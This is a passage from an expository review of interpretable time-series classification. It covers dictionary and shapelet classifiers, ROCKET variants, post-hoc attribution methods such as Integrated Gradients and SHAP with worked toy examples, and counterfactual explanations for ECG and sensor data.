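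Symbolic Fourier Approximation (SFA) produces words that are even harder to interpret. It describes each window as a sum of waves, keeps the slowest few, and turns the two numbers describing each wave into letters. Dropping the fast waves removes much of the noise. The boundaries between letters come from the training data and differ for each position in the word. In an example from Le Nguyen and colleagues, the letter *b* stands for values from 0.64 to 1.34 in the third position and from −0.59 to 1.55 in the fourth.

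Both methods usually slide a window along the series and produce a word at each step. The simplest dictionary classifiers count how often each word occurs and find the training series with the most similar counts. Counting suits patterns that repeat, such as heartbeats, but it ignores where in the recording the words occur.

MrSEQL, a classifier by Le Nguyen and colleagues, instead learns a weight for each useful string of letters. A four-letter alphabet gives more than four billion possible 16-letter words, and the program also searches the shorter strings within them. It can search this space because a long string never occurs more often than any string inside it. If *cccb* is too rare to be useful, the program can skip every longer string that contains it.

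The training procedure chooses weights *β* that make

Σ log(1 + e^(−*y* *β*·*x*)) + a penalty on the weights

as small as possible. Here *x* records which strings a training series contains, and *y* is +1 or −1 depending on its class. The product *β*·*x* is the series' score, and the loss is small when the score has the same sign as *y*. MrSEQL repeats the search for several window lengths, because a short window catches a brief spike and a long one catches a gradual rise. It can then pool the strings it has selected and fit a single set of weights to all of them.

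MrSQM, its successor, is also a linear model on SAX and SFA words but selects strings differently. According to Middlehurst and colleagues, it ranks the frequent strings and then either tests which ones differ between classes or samples them at random. Random sampling helps avoid choosing many near-duplicates.

### From word weights back to time points

A list of weighted strings would mean little to a doctor. In a dataset of hand movements, for example, one of the most important strings MrSEQL found was *cbaab*, with a weight of 0.066. Le Nguyen and colleagues therefore map the weights back onto the series. They start with a score of zero at every time point. For each string in the model, they find every place it occurs in the series, divide its weight by the number of places, and add the result to the score at each place.

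Suppose a 12-point series contains *bda* once, at points 1 to 6, and *aa* twice, at points 5 to 8 and 9 to 12. The model gives *bda* a weight of +0.6 and *aa* a weight of −0.2, so each of the two occurrences of *aa* contributes −0.1.

| Time points | From *bda* | From *aa* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 5–6 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 7–12 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The series scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 overall, which is positive, and the picture shows that the evidence comes mainly from the first half. In the hand-movement data, where people either drew a gun or pointed a finger, this method highlighted a small bump at the start, where the hand lifts the gun, and a dip at the end, where an empty hand moves past where the holster would be.

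The result looks like a heatmap for a neural network, but it comes directly from the weights that produced the label. It shows where the model's evidence is in the series, but not exactly how much each point contributed. The scores at the 12 time points add up to 2.8 rather than 0.4 because a long string colours more points than a short one.

Highlighting also can't show that a string is missing. If the model had a string for the P wave that counted against atrial fibrillation, a patient without P waves would get a higher score for atrial fibrillation, but nothing on the ECG would be highlighted to explain the increase.

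The mapping also works much better for SAX than for SFA. Le Nguyen and colleagues could have marked the location of each SFA word too, but they knew of no good way to visualise a feature that describes frequencies. They used only SAX words in their explanations, although their most accurate model combined both kinds.

### Thousands of random filters

ROCKET (Random Convolutional Kernel Transform) randomly generates thousands of filters like those in a deep network. It summarises each filter's output and trains a linear model on the summaries, but doesn't train the filters themselves.

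The filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the first value in a window from the third. Sliding it over A gives 3, 0, −3, −1, and sliding it over B gives 1, 0, −1, −1. ROCKET keeps two numbers from each filter, the maximum and the proportion of positive values. The maximum is 3 for A and 1 for B, but the proportion is a quarter for both, so only the maximum differs between them. Each filter also has a bias, a constant that the program adds to every output. With a bias of −2, a quarter of A's outputs are still positive but none of B's are, so the proportion differs too.

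According to Middlehurst and colleagues, ROCKET's filters have 7, 9 or 11 random weights, with random gaps between the points they cover. A filter with nine weights that covers every 32nd point spans about half a second of an ECG. The linear model, a ridge classifier, multiplies each summary by a learned weight and adds up the products. It penalises large weights, so it tends to spread influence among many similar filters.

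MiniROCKET, a faster version of ROCKET, uses filters whose nine weights each take one of two values. It keeps only the proportion of positive values in each filter's output. MultiROCKET adds three more summaries of the output, including the longest unbroken run of positive values, and also applies the filters to the differences between successive points in the series.

Shapelets and ROCKET filters both slide along the series. A shapelet comes from a real recording, so a cardiologist can recognize it as a piece of a heartbeat. A ROCKET filter is a list of random numbers that may not resemble anything a heart produces. ROCKET's last step is linear, like MrSEQL's, but ROCKET doesn't provide a picture for the user.

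### Which of these models can a person read?

A small shapelet tree is easy to interpret. A tree with three levels contains at most seven comparisons, and a patient's label depends on at most three of them. A doctor could print the whole tree on one page and check every shapelet against what she knows about the heart.

Nearest neighbour with DTW is readable in a more limited sense. The local explanation is a single past case, but the global explanation is the distance rule plus every stored recording, which would be about 21,800 ECGs for a classifier that stored all of PTB-XL. Combining several distances makes the classifier harder to read. The Elastic Ensemble takes a weighted vote among 11 nearest-neighbour classifiers, each with its own definition of distance, so one patient could have 11 different "most similar" cases.

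For classifiers that turn a series into a list of features, Middlehurst and colleagues give these sizes:

| Classifier | What it measures | Features per series |
|---|---|---|
| Catch22 | Statistics of the whole series | 22 |
| MiniROCKET | One summary per filter | 10,000 |
| ROCKET | Two summaries per filter | about 20,000 |
| RDST | Three measurements per random shapelet | 30,000 for 10,000 shapelets |
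| WEASEL 2.0 | Counts of SFA words | 30,000–70,000 |
| MultiROCKET | Four summaries per filter, for the signal and for its changes | about 50,000 |

A classifier that uses shapelets can still be hard to interpret. RDST (Random Dilated Shapelet Transform) takes thousands or tens of thousands of random subsequences from the training data as its shapelets. For each one, it records the smallest distance between the shapelet and the series, where that distance occurs, and how often the shapelet appears. A person could understand any one of these shapelets by looking at it, but there are too many to inspect them all.

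WEASEL 2.0 has a similar problem with words. It applies 50 to 150 random versions of SFA, each with its own window length and spacing. Each word has eight positions filled from two letters, so each version has 256 possible words, and the same word means something different in each version.

RDST, WEASEL 2.0 and the ROCKET family all end in a linear model, in which each feature contributes its value times its weight to the score. Such a model can be harder to interpret than people often assume. MultiROCKET produces 50,000 contributions for each patient's ECG, which would take almost 14 hours to read at one per second, and hardly any of the features have a name. A list of the ten largest contributions would be short and accurate, but they might account for only a small part of the score.

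Similar features make even a shorter list hard to read. An example model from Le Nguyen and colleagues includes *ccdbc*, *cccdbc* and *cccdbcdda*, each with its own small weight. These strings overlap and describe almost the same shape, so the weight of any one string is a poor measure of the shape's importance.

Voting also makes decisions harder to interpret. *Explainable time series tweaking* (2018) treats a forest of random shapelet trees as opaque, even though each branch of each tree tests only whether a shapelet is present. HIVE-COTE 2.0 is an ensemble of ensembles that combines a shapelet classifier, an interval forest, an ensemble of dictionary classifiers and an ensemble of ROCKET classifiers. All four may classify a patient as having atrial fibrillation for unrelated reasons, and each classification is itself the result of many smaller votes.

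To make a classifier readable, its designers have to keep it small deliberately, whatever family it belongs to and even if it is linear. Catch22's developers, for example, started with a toolbox that computes more than 7,700 statistics, removed the weak ones, grouped the rest into 22 clusters and took one from each, with interpretability as one of their criteria. They then trained a decision tree on the 22 statistics. Middlehurst and colleagues trained a random forest on the same statistics, which loses much of the readability the short list was meant to provide.

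### Do people understand what they see?

Most claims that people can understand shapelets and word weights rest on demonstrations. Huang and colleagues present two usage scenarios with domain experts, one on public ECGs and one on preterm labour. Le Nguyen and colleagues asked an expert in the biomechanics of jumping to judge their highlighted signals. Ten volunteers wore a motion sensor on one foot and jumped normally, with bent legs, or with a stumble on landing. The model highlighted the moments when the jumper stumbled or bent their legs, which the expert found useful, especially when compared with a normal jump. The highlighting also suggested a difference in the first landing spike that was new to the expert.

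That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of one expert who already knew what each kind of jump involved. There seems to be no controlled experiment on whether seeing shapelets or word weights helps people understand a classifier.

The closest evidence comes from *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* by Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026). They showed 20 people, mostly computer science graduate students, three typical series from each class that a MiniROCKET classifier had learned. The participants then predicted how the classifier would label ten new series. They agreed with the classifier 78% of the time with the examples alone, and 86% of the time when they also had rules that a language model had written from the examples, in phrases like "early baseline near zero".

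Most of the improvement came from one simple dataset with 24 points per series, where agreement rose from 80% to 93%. On ECG200, agreement rose only from 77% to 79%, but participants' average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. A similar result in a hospital would be bad, because doctors would feel much surer of their predictions while hardly getting better at them.

The study is small, and the rules came from a separate language model rather than MiniROCKET, so it can't settle whether people would understand the rules of a shapelet tree. It is more relevant to nearest-neighbour explanations, where people also compare a new series with labelled examples. Even there, people may differ a lot in how well they do. Participants given only the examples scored 80% on the simple dataset in this study, but 66% in an earlier experiment cited by Martí-Pérez and colleagues. Within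 the study, people who were used to reading time-series plots did better, while experience with machine learning made no clear difference.

People without that practice may get little from even a flexible tool. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun et al., 2025) describes an earlier system that let users inspect a classifier and form their own idea of how it worked. Users without expertise could not take advantage of it.

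## Scoring the time points a deep model used

Le Nguyen and colleagues could highlight the moment a jumper stumbled because each weight in their model belonged to a word, and each word had a place in the series. A deep network's weights don't belong to places in the series, so producing a similar picture requires a post-hoc attribution method. Dozens of these methods exist, and they can give very different scores for the same prediction.

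A toy model that multiplies the values at two time points, *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂, makes the differences easier to see. If the values are 2 and 3, the output is 6, and we want to know how much each point contributed to it. In a real classifier, *F* would be the probability of a label such as atrial fibrillation, and each *x*ᵢ would be one measurement from one ECG lead.

### Gradients and activation maps

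Gradient saliency scores each point by how fast the output changes when that point changes slightly:

score of point *i* = ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ.

Training software already computes gradients, so one backward pass through the network scores all 60,000 numbers in an ECG. In the toy model, the gradient for each point is the other point's value, so the scores are (3, 2). These scores correctly measure sensitivity, since raising the first point by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, but they don't divide the output of 6 between the two points.

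Gradients can also miss an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on that input. The same thing can happen when an ECG network gives its chosen label a probability close to 1, because small changes to the signal then hardly affect that probability.

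Class activation maps (CAM) start from the other end of the network. Suppose the last filtering layer produces several series *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and the network averages each one over time and multiplies the average by a weight *w*ₖ for the class. The map is

CAM(*t*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*t*).

If *A*₁ = (0, 3, 0) has a weight of 2 and *A*₂ = (0, 0, 3) has a weight of −1, the map is (0, 6, −3). Its average, 1, is the class score apart from any constant the network adds. Grad-CAM, a later version, replaces the weights with average gradients, so it also works on networks without the averaging step. It also sets negative values in the map to zero.

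The map is only as detailed as the last layer's output. If the network has shortened 5,000 time points to 50 positions by that layer, each score covers about a fifth of a second of the ECG, which is longer than a normal QRS complex. The map also doesn't separate the leads, because the network's first layer has already mixed them.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), avoids the problem with flat outputs by looking at the gradient along a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

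IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The method averages each point's gradient along the path and multiplies the average by the point's change from its baseline value. In the toy model with a baseline of (0, 0), the two points have values 2α and 3α at a fraction α of the way along the path. The gradient for the first point is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the point's value changes by 2, so its score is 3. The gradient for the second point averages 1 and its value changes by 3, so its score is also 3.

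The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by summing gradients at a series of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough.

With a baseline of (1, 1), the scores change to (2, 3), even though the model and the input are the same. They now add up to 5, the difference between the toy model's output for the input (6) and its output at the baseline (1).

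The usual baseline for a time series is all zeros, which for an ECG is a flat line. This is an awkward choice for atrial fibrillation because a flat line has no P waves, so a network might well give it a high probability of the disease. If that probability were 0.6, the scores for a patient at 0.9 would explain only the remaining 0.3. The patient's own ECG is also close to zero where the P wave should be. The factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is therefore close to zero there, and that stretch gets almost no score, however much the network relies on its flatness.

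One solution is to use a different class as the baseline. *Exploring Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Forest Classification* (2026) does this with satellite time series, so that the scores show what separates similar forest types. With a healthy ECG as the baseline, a missing P wave could get a large score. But the path may then pass through signals that no heart produces. Halfway between two ECGs whose beats don't line up, there are twice as many R peaks, each about half as high. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that such paths can introduce unrealistic sensitivities even when both ends are realistic.

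Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG with axioms instead of experiments because they couldn't find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. One axiom is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's claims that IG was the only method to meet its requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out IG among a class of methods, but these results don't establish which baseline a hospital should use.

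### Replacing parts of the signal

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one point and records how much the output falls:

score of point *i* = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with *x*ᵢ replaced).

Setting either point to zero in the toy model reduces the output from 6 to 0, so each point scores 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the original output.

Occlusion can also give too little credit to a time point when another carries the same information. If a model outputs the larger of two points and both equal 1, replacing either one with zero leaves the output at 1, so both score zero. The same can happen with an ECG of ten similar heartbeats, since the network may not need any particular one. In forecasting experiments, *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from changing one input at a time gave too little credit to information that another input could supply.

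LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces several parts at once. For a time series, the program first cuts the signal into segments. It then makes many altered versions, each described by a list *z* with a 1 for every segment left alone and a 0 for every segment replaced. It runs the network on all of them and fits a linear model

*g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z*₁ + *φ*₂*z*₂ + …

by making

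Σ π(*z*) × [*F*(altered series) − *g*(*z*)]² + a penalty for complexity

as small as possible. The weight π(*z*) is larger for versions closer to the original, and each *φ* is the score of a segment.

In the toy model, each point can be a segment. The original series has an output of 6, and the three versions with one or both points replaced by zeros have an output of 0. With no penalty, LIME's scores are (3, 3) if all four versions have equal weight, and (4, 4) if a version's weight halves with each replaced point. For the original series, the fitted model gives 4.5 in the first case and 5.3 in the second, instead of 6.

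Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights are heuristic and offer SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as a principled alternative. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the parts in the set *S* keep their original values, and there are *n* parts in total, the score of part *i* is

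*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the same as restoring the parts one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much the output rises when part *i* goes back in. In the toy model with a zero baseline, whichever point goes in first adds 0 and the other adds 6, so each scores 3 on average.

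Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output by adding up scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing part gets a score of zero, and if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score doesn't fall. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, fits the same sort of linear model as LIME but uses weights that produce Shapley values. With ten segments, a version of the series with one segment replaced gets 70 times the weight of a version with five replaced. A version with nine replaced gets the same weight as a version with one replaced, whereas LIME would give it much less.

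The theorem doesn't specify how to represent a missing part. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average output given the known values, but programs usually assume that the parts are independent. Consecutive ECG measurements, taken two milliseconds apart, are far from independent.

### What the toy model shows

| Method | What the score measures | Scores for (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | (3, 2) |
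| Occlusion, zeros | Loss when one point disappears | (6, 6) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Share of the rise from 0 to 6, moving both points together | (3, 3) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | Share of the same rise, adding the points one by one in every order | (3, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | Share of the rise from 1 to 6 | (2, 3) |

All of these scores are correct, because each method measures something different. A doctor needs something like the gradient to check whether a small measurement error could change the label, and something like occlusion to check whether a loose electrode would. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows its method and baseline, even if it was computed correctly.

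IG and Shapley values agree in the toy model, but they can differ in others. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two points, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. IG gives all the credit to the first point because its value sets the output all along the path, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

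The scores also don't show how the points work together. A model that computes 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ has the same output of 6 for this input and the same IG scores of (3, 3). But if the first point rises from 2 to 4, the product becomes 12 and the sum becomes 9. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that this makes single scores structurally inadequate for time series, where the effect of a value often depends on what came before it. That seems right for working out the network's rule, but the limitation matters less if a doctor only wants to know where to look.

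### Cutting the series into segments

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network on every combination of original and replaced parts. A series of 500 time points has 2^500 combinations, a 151-digit number, but grouping the points into ten segments reduces this to 1,024, which is easily manageable. With ten segments in each of twelve leads, there are 2^120 combinations, so the program has to estimate the scores from a random sample of them.

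Segments also make the replacements more meaningful. Changing one measurement in an ECG leaves a two-millisecond notch that the network may ignore, while replacing a segment can remove a whole wave.

But the program has to fill the gap, because most classifiers can't handle missing values. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč et al., 2020) compares six options: zeros, the average at each time point, the overall average, two kinds of random noise, and a piece of another real series. Zeros can create a sudden jump at the edge of the segment, and noise may be unlike anything in the training data. A piece of a real series is more natural, but the scores then show what distinguishes this recording from that one, so *timeXplain* averages over several real series.

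They applied their method to two classifiers of the hand-movement data that Le Nguyen and colleagues used. For one recording of a gun draw, a shapelet classifier relied mostly on the absence of the dip that appears at the end of a recording when the hand is empty. WEASEL, which uses symbolic words, relied mainly on the draw itself. The shapelet result is useful because highlighting the words a model found can't show that it relied on something missing.

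Cutting the series into segments loses detail because every point in a segment gets the same score, which is reasonable only if neighbouring points affect the output in similar ways. If we cut a ten-second ECG into ten pieces, each contains about one heartbeat, and the scores can't show whether the P wave or the QRS complex mattered. If one wave raises the probability of atrial fibrillation and the next lowers it by the same amount, the segment may score zero. A boundary in the middle of a P wave can split the wave's effect between two segments, so that neither looks important. Even in the toy model, putting both points in one segment gives it a score of 6 but doesn't show how much each point contributed.

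*ShapeX* (2025) tries to find better places to cut than equal slices, and scores the resulting shapelet-like segments. In one test on artificial data with a known pattern, it got 0.74 for picking out the right points, compared with 0.48 for IG, where 1 is perfect.

### Methods made for time series

Researchers have used TimeSHAP, which adapts SHAP to sequences, to explain fraud detection. According to *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), TimeSHAP's main change to SHAP is grouping time steps. In a long list of transactions, for instance, the oldest ones often matter little, so TimeSHAP can treat them as one part and keep the recent ones separate. It can also score a whole time step or a whole channel.

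Temporal Saliency Rescaling handles the same two dimensions, time and channel, differently. According to Peter and colleagues, it masks time points and channels separately and multiplies the two scores. This keeps an unimportant channel from scoring highly just because another channel was important at the same moment.

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) suits models that update their prediction as new measurements arrive. Suppose an intensive-care model raises a patient's risk of death from 0.2 to 0.6 after an hour's new readings. FIT measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. It then compares the new prediction with one based on the past plus a single new reading, such as heart rate:

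score = KL(new prediction, old prediction) − KL(new prediction, prediction with heart rate only).

If the heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 0.5, its score is 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36, so the heart rate accounts for nearly all of the shift. The score can miss a reading that matters only later, when something else confirms it. WinIT, a successor, therefore adds up a reading's effect over a window of time.

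Dynamask learns its scores by trial and improvement. Each point gets a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original value and 0 replaces it, for instance with an average of its neighbours. The program adjusts the mask to minimise

change in the prediction + λ₁ × (amount kept) + λ₂ × Σ|*m*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ|.

The last term discourages sudden changes in the mask between neighbouring points, so the mask tends to keep continuous stretches. The user chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which control how much of the series is highlighted and how smooth the mask is. Extrmask, a later version, also learns the values that replace the removed points.

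A program must repeat this optimisation for every recording. TimeX instead trains a second network once to produce masks for any input, along with a surrogate model that imitates the original classifier. Its successor, TimeX++, looks for a small part of the series that preserves the label and fills in the rest so that the result resembles real data. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports that TimeX++ takes 6 to 7 milliseconds per explanation and Dynamask takes 150 to 800. The disadvantage is that this approach adds another black box, and *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees a surrogate's fidelity to the model it imitates.

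A mask can also highlight a part of the signal that is enough to preserve the label but not necessary for it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, give the example of a heart attack that raises a segment of the ECG in some leads and lowers it in the opposite ones. Either change may be enough for the network to make the diagnosis, so a mask trained only to preserve the prediction could highlight either. But if the network relies mainly on the raised segment, hiding the lowered one makes no difference to the prediction.

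In one recording from the Epilepsy dataset, Ma and colleagues found that the half of the series TimeX selected was enough to keep the label, but removing it reduced the network's confidence by only 0.001. Removing the half selected by their own method, TimePNS, reduced confidence by 0.74. TimePNS first learns a mask in the usual way, together with a model of the hidden factors behind the series and how they affect one another over time. It then changes these factors one at a time, turns the result back into a signal, and gives more weight to factors whose change lowers the network's confidence. The scores therefore depend on how well the extra model describes the data, and the repeated changes require a lot of computation.

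### Old and new methods compared

The newest methods don't clearly beat the older ones. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) tested 14 methods on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. The test removed the 50 highest-scoring points one by one and added up the changes in the prediction, so a higher total means the method found more influential points. Plain IG scored 0.34, ahead of Extrmask at 0.20 and TimeX++ at 0.03. Only the paper's own improved version of IG did better, at 0.37.

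That version, TIMING, addresses a limitation of IG with a zero baseline, which shrinks the entire series at once. An ECG at half height still has all its waves in the right order, so IG never measures how the model responds when that order is disrupted. TIMING randomly keeps some segments at their original values while it shrinks the rest, and averages the results over many such choices.

In the toy model, if we keep the second point at 3 and shrink only the first, the first point scores 6. If we shrink both, it scores 3. With each case equally likely, both points score 4.5, for a total of 9, so the scores no longer add up to the output. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss and argue that averaging over several contexts is worth it.

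An AI agent has since found a variant that beats TIMING on one benchmark. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do machine-learning research, gave a GPT-5-based agent the same problem without showing it TIMING's solution. The agent applied IG to the gap between the predicted class and the next most likely one. For an ECG, this would mean explaining why the label was atrial fibrillation and not, say, another fast rhythm. On data from wearable motion sensors, the variant scored 0.59 against TIMING's 0.46 when average values replaced the removed points, but 0.53 against 0.60 when zeros replaced them. The agent made 13 attempts and guided each one by the benchmark score, so the variant may perform less well on other data.

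Ma and colleagues report that TimePNS beats TimeX++ and Dynamask, but their comparison includes neither IG nor TIMING. Researchers don't currently agree on which method is best. Someone who needs a heatmap now could reasonably start with IG and a carefully chosen baseline.

### Scoring frequencies instead of time points

All the scores so far are for points in time. In a voice or brain recording, the informative part may instead be a frequency that runs through the whole signal. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, show how to explain a network's predictions by frequency without retraining it.

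Their method, DFT-LRP, starts with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network. Each unit *j* in a layer has some relevance *R*ⱼ, and LRP divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ.

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, often its value times the connecting weight. At the bottom, every time point has a relevance score. (LRP breaks Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom about identical networks, because the scores depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself.)

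DFT-LRP adds a step that turns the relevance scores for time points into scores for frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) writes any series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, so the value at each time point is the sum of the waves' values there. If a time point has a value of 3 and a relevance of 6, and a slow wave contributes 2 of the value and a fast wave 1, the slow wave gets 4 of the relevance and the fast wave gets 2. Each frequency's score is the sum of its wave's shares over all time points, and the total relevance stays the same.

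Vielhaben and colleagues tried this on AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits from 60 people, with a network that identified the speaker's sex correctly 92% of the time. Over time, the relevance was spread fairly evenly across the loud parts of the recording. Expressed by frequency, it was concentrated at 182–255 hertz for women and 99–156 hertz for men, almost entirely within the known pitch ranges of their voices. Other bands at higher frequencies matched the overtones.

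Another network, trained directly on the frequencies, was right 98% of the time, more often than the first. Its relevance scores had an average correlation of only 0.43 with those of the first network. It mostly used the basic pitch and ignored the overtones, but for women it also used 18–20 hertz, which is far below any voice and must be noise. Comparing the two networks on accuracy alone would have missed this reliance on noise.

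In a clearer test, Vielhaben and colleagues added background noise only to recordings of the word "zero" and trained a network to recognise digits. The network learned to rely on the noise, and labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero whatever the speaker said. The only visible clue to this in the relevance scores over time was some relevance in the silence before and after the word, but the scores by frequency were concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

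Scoring only time points or only frequencies loses information about the other. A compromise is to split the signal into short windows and score the frequencies in each, but short windows blur the frequencies. In an artificial task where the right frequencies were known, DFT-LRP assigned them 94% of the positive relevance when applied to the whole signal, but only 36% with windows a tenth as long.

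Masks can work on frequencies too. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) presents XACT, a method that learns which combinations of time and frequency a network needs to keep its prediction. It penalises masks that highlight regions where the signal has almost no energy. On artificial telephone tones, each made of two frequencies and mixed with misleading ones, 97% of XACT's top two choices were correct, compared with 84% for LRP. On one recording of REM sleep, XACT highlighted a small region around 5 hertz, a frequency common in that stage, while LRP highlighted large areas. No method scored best on every measure for the real recordings.

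The most worrying example is an ECG network that sorted single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the scores along the time axis were highest at the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. But when scored by frequency, 44.3% of test beats had their highest score at frequency zero, which is the average height of the signal. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. This may be too strong, because their scores measure contributions relative to a signal of zero, so an offset shared by every beat could score highly without helping to tell the types apart. Shifting the recordings up or down and checking whether the predicted labels change would test this directly.

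## Explaining a deep model by patterns, rules and counterfactuals

A heatmap can show that a network relied on the stretch of an ECG just after the QRS complex, but not whether that stretch was too high, too flat or the wrong shape. Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, find heatmaps hard for both experts and non-experts to interpret, and of limited use unless people can also experiment with the signal. Other post-hoc methods therefore explain a prediction with an altered series, a written rule or a recognisable pattern.

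### Borrowing from a series with another label

*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) presents Native Guide, a method that builds a counterfactual (an altered input that gets a different label) from a real recording. The method first searches the training series with a different label for the one most similar to the original. It then uses attribution scores to find that neighbour's most influential stretch and copies it into the same place in the original. If the model's label doesn't change, the method copies a slightly longer stretch and tries again, in the worst case until it has copied the whole neighbour.

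Suppose a classifier receives force curves of six readings from a crimping press and labels a curve faulty if readings 2 to 4 add up to more than 4. Native Guide has access only to the labels and scores, not to this rule. The original curve, (0, 2, 5, 2, 0, 1), is faulty because those three readings add up to 9. The most similar non-faulty curve is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

If the third reading has the highest score, the program copies it first and gets (0, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1). The sum is now 5, so the curve is still labelled "faulty". The program then copies the fourth reading as well and gets (0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1). The sum falls to 4, and the label changes to "sound". An engineer would see her own curve with the peak removed.

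The program copies by position, so the two series need to line up. If the neighbour's heartbeats come at different times, the program might paste a P wave into the middle of a QRS complex. For such data, Delaney and colleagues suggest blending the two series with a method based on dynamic time warping, although they tested only the simpler copying.

### Close, sparse and realistic

Delaney and colleagues want a counterfactual to be close to the original, to change little of it, and to look like a real series. Closeness is measured with a distance, such as the Euclidean distance or the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute changes). Sparsity usually means changing few values, but for time series they prefer changing one continuous stretch to changing scattered points. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the same source as the training data. They also want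 several different counterfactuals for each case, which Native Guide can produce by starting from the next most similar neighbours.

These aims conflict even in the six-reading example:

| Counterfactual | Readings changed | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour itself: (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 7 | 4.36 |
| Native Guide: (0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 4.12 |
| Lower only the peak: (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 5.00 |
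| Lower readings 2 to 4 equally: (0, 0.33, 3.33, 0.33, 0, 1) | 3 | 5 | 2.89 |

The last curve has the smallest Euclidean distance, but it still has a tall spike that a sound joint might never produce. Lowering only the peak changes the fewest readings but leaves a dip where the peak was. The neighbour is certainly realistic, because it is a real curve, but it also differs in the last reading, which is unrelated to the label.

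The best-known general method, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, looks for an altered input *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − target)² + distance(*x*, *x*′).

The first term pushes the model's output towards the desired label, and the second keeps the changes small. Neither term measures whether the result is realistic. When Delaney and colleagues applied this method to a convolutional network on five UCR datasets, the counterfactuals were close to the originals but often contained erratic spikes.

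Delaney and colleagues then used programs that detect unusual data to count unrealistic counterfactuals. On the ECG200 heartbeats, one detector flagged 50% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method and 16% of Native Guide's. A second detector flagged similar shares, 28% and 26%. On a dataset of simulated shapes, the first detector flagged half of Native Guide's counterfactuals too. Native Guide's counterfactuals seem more realistic overall, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the detector, and Delaney and colleagues call for tests with human experts.

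Later methods haven't removed the conflict. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, sort existing algorithms into six families and find no single solution that suits every task. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares several algorithms on an artificial dataset. CoMTE and AB-CF changed a large part of the series. M-CELS usually failed to change the label, and CONFETTI changed few points, but its results were not very robust to noise. The paper's own method did best, but the examples were chosen to present it.

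### One prediction explained three ways

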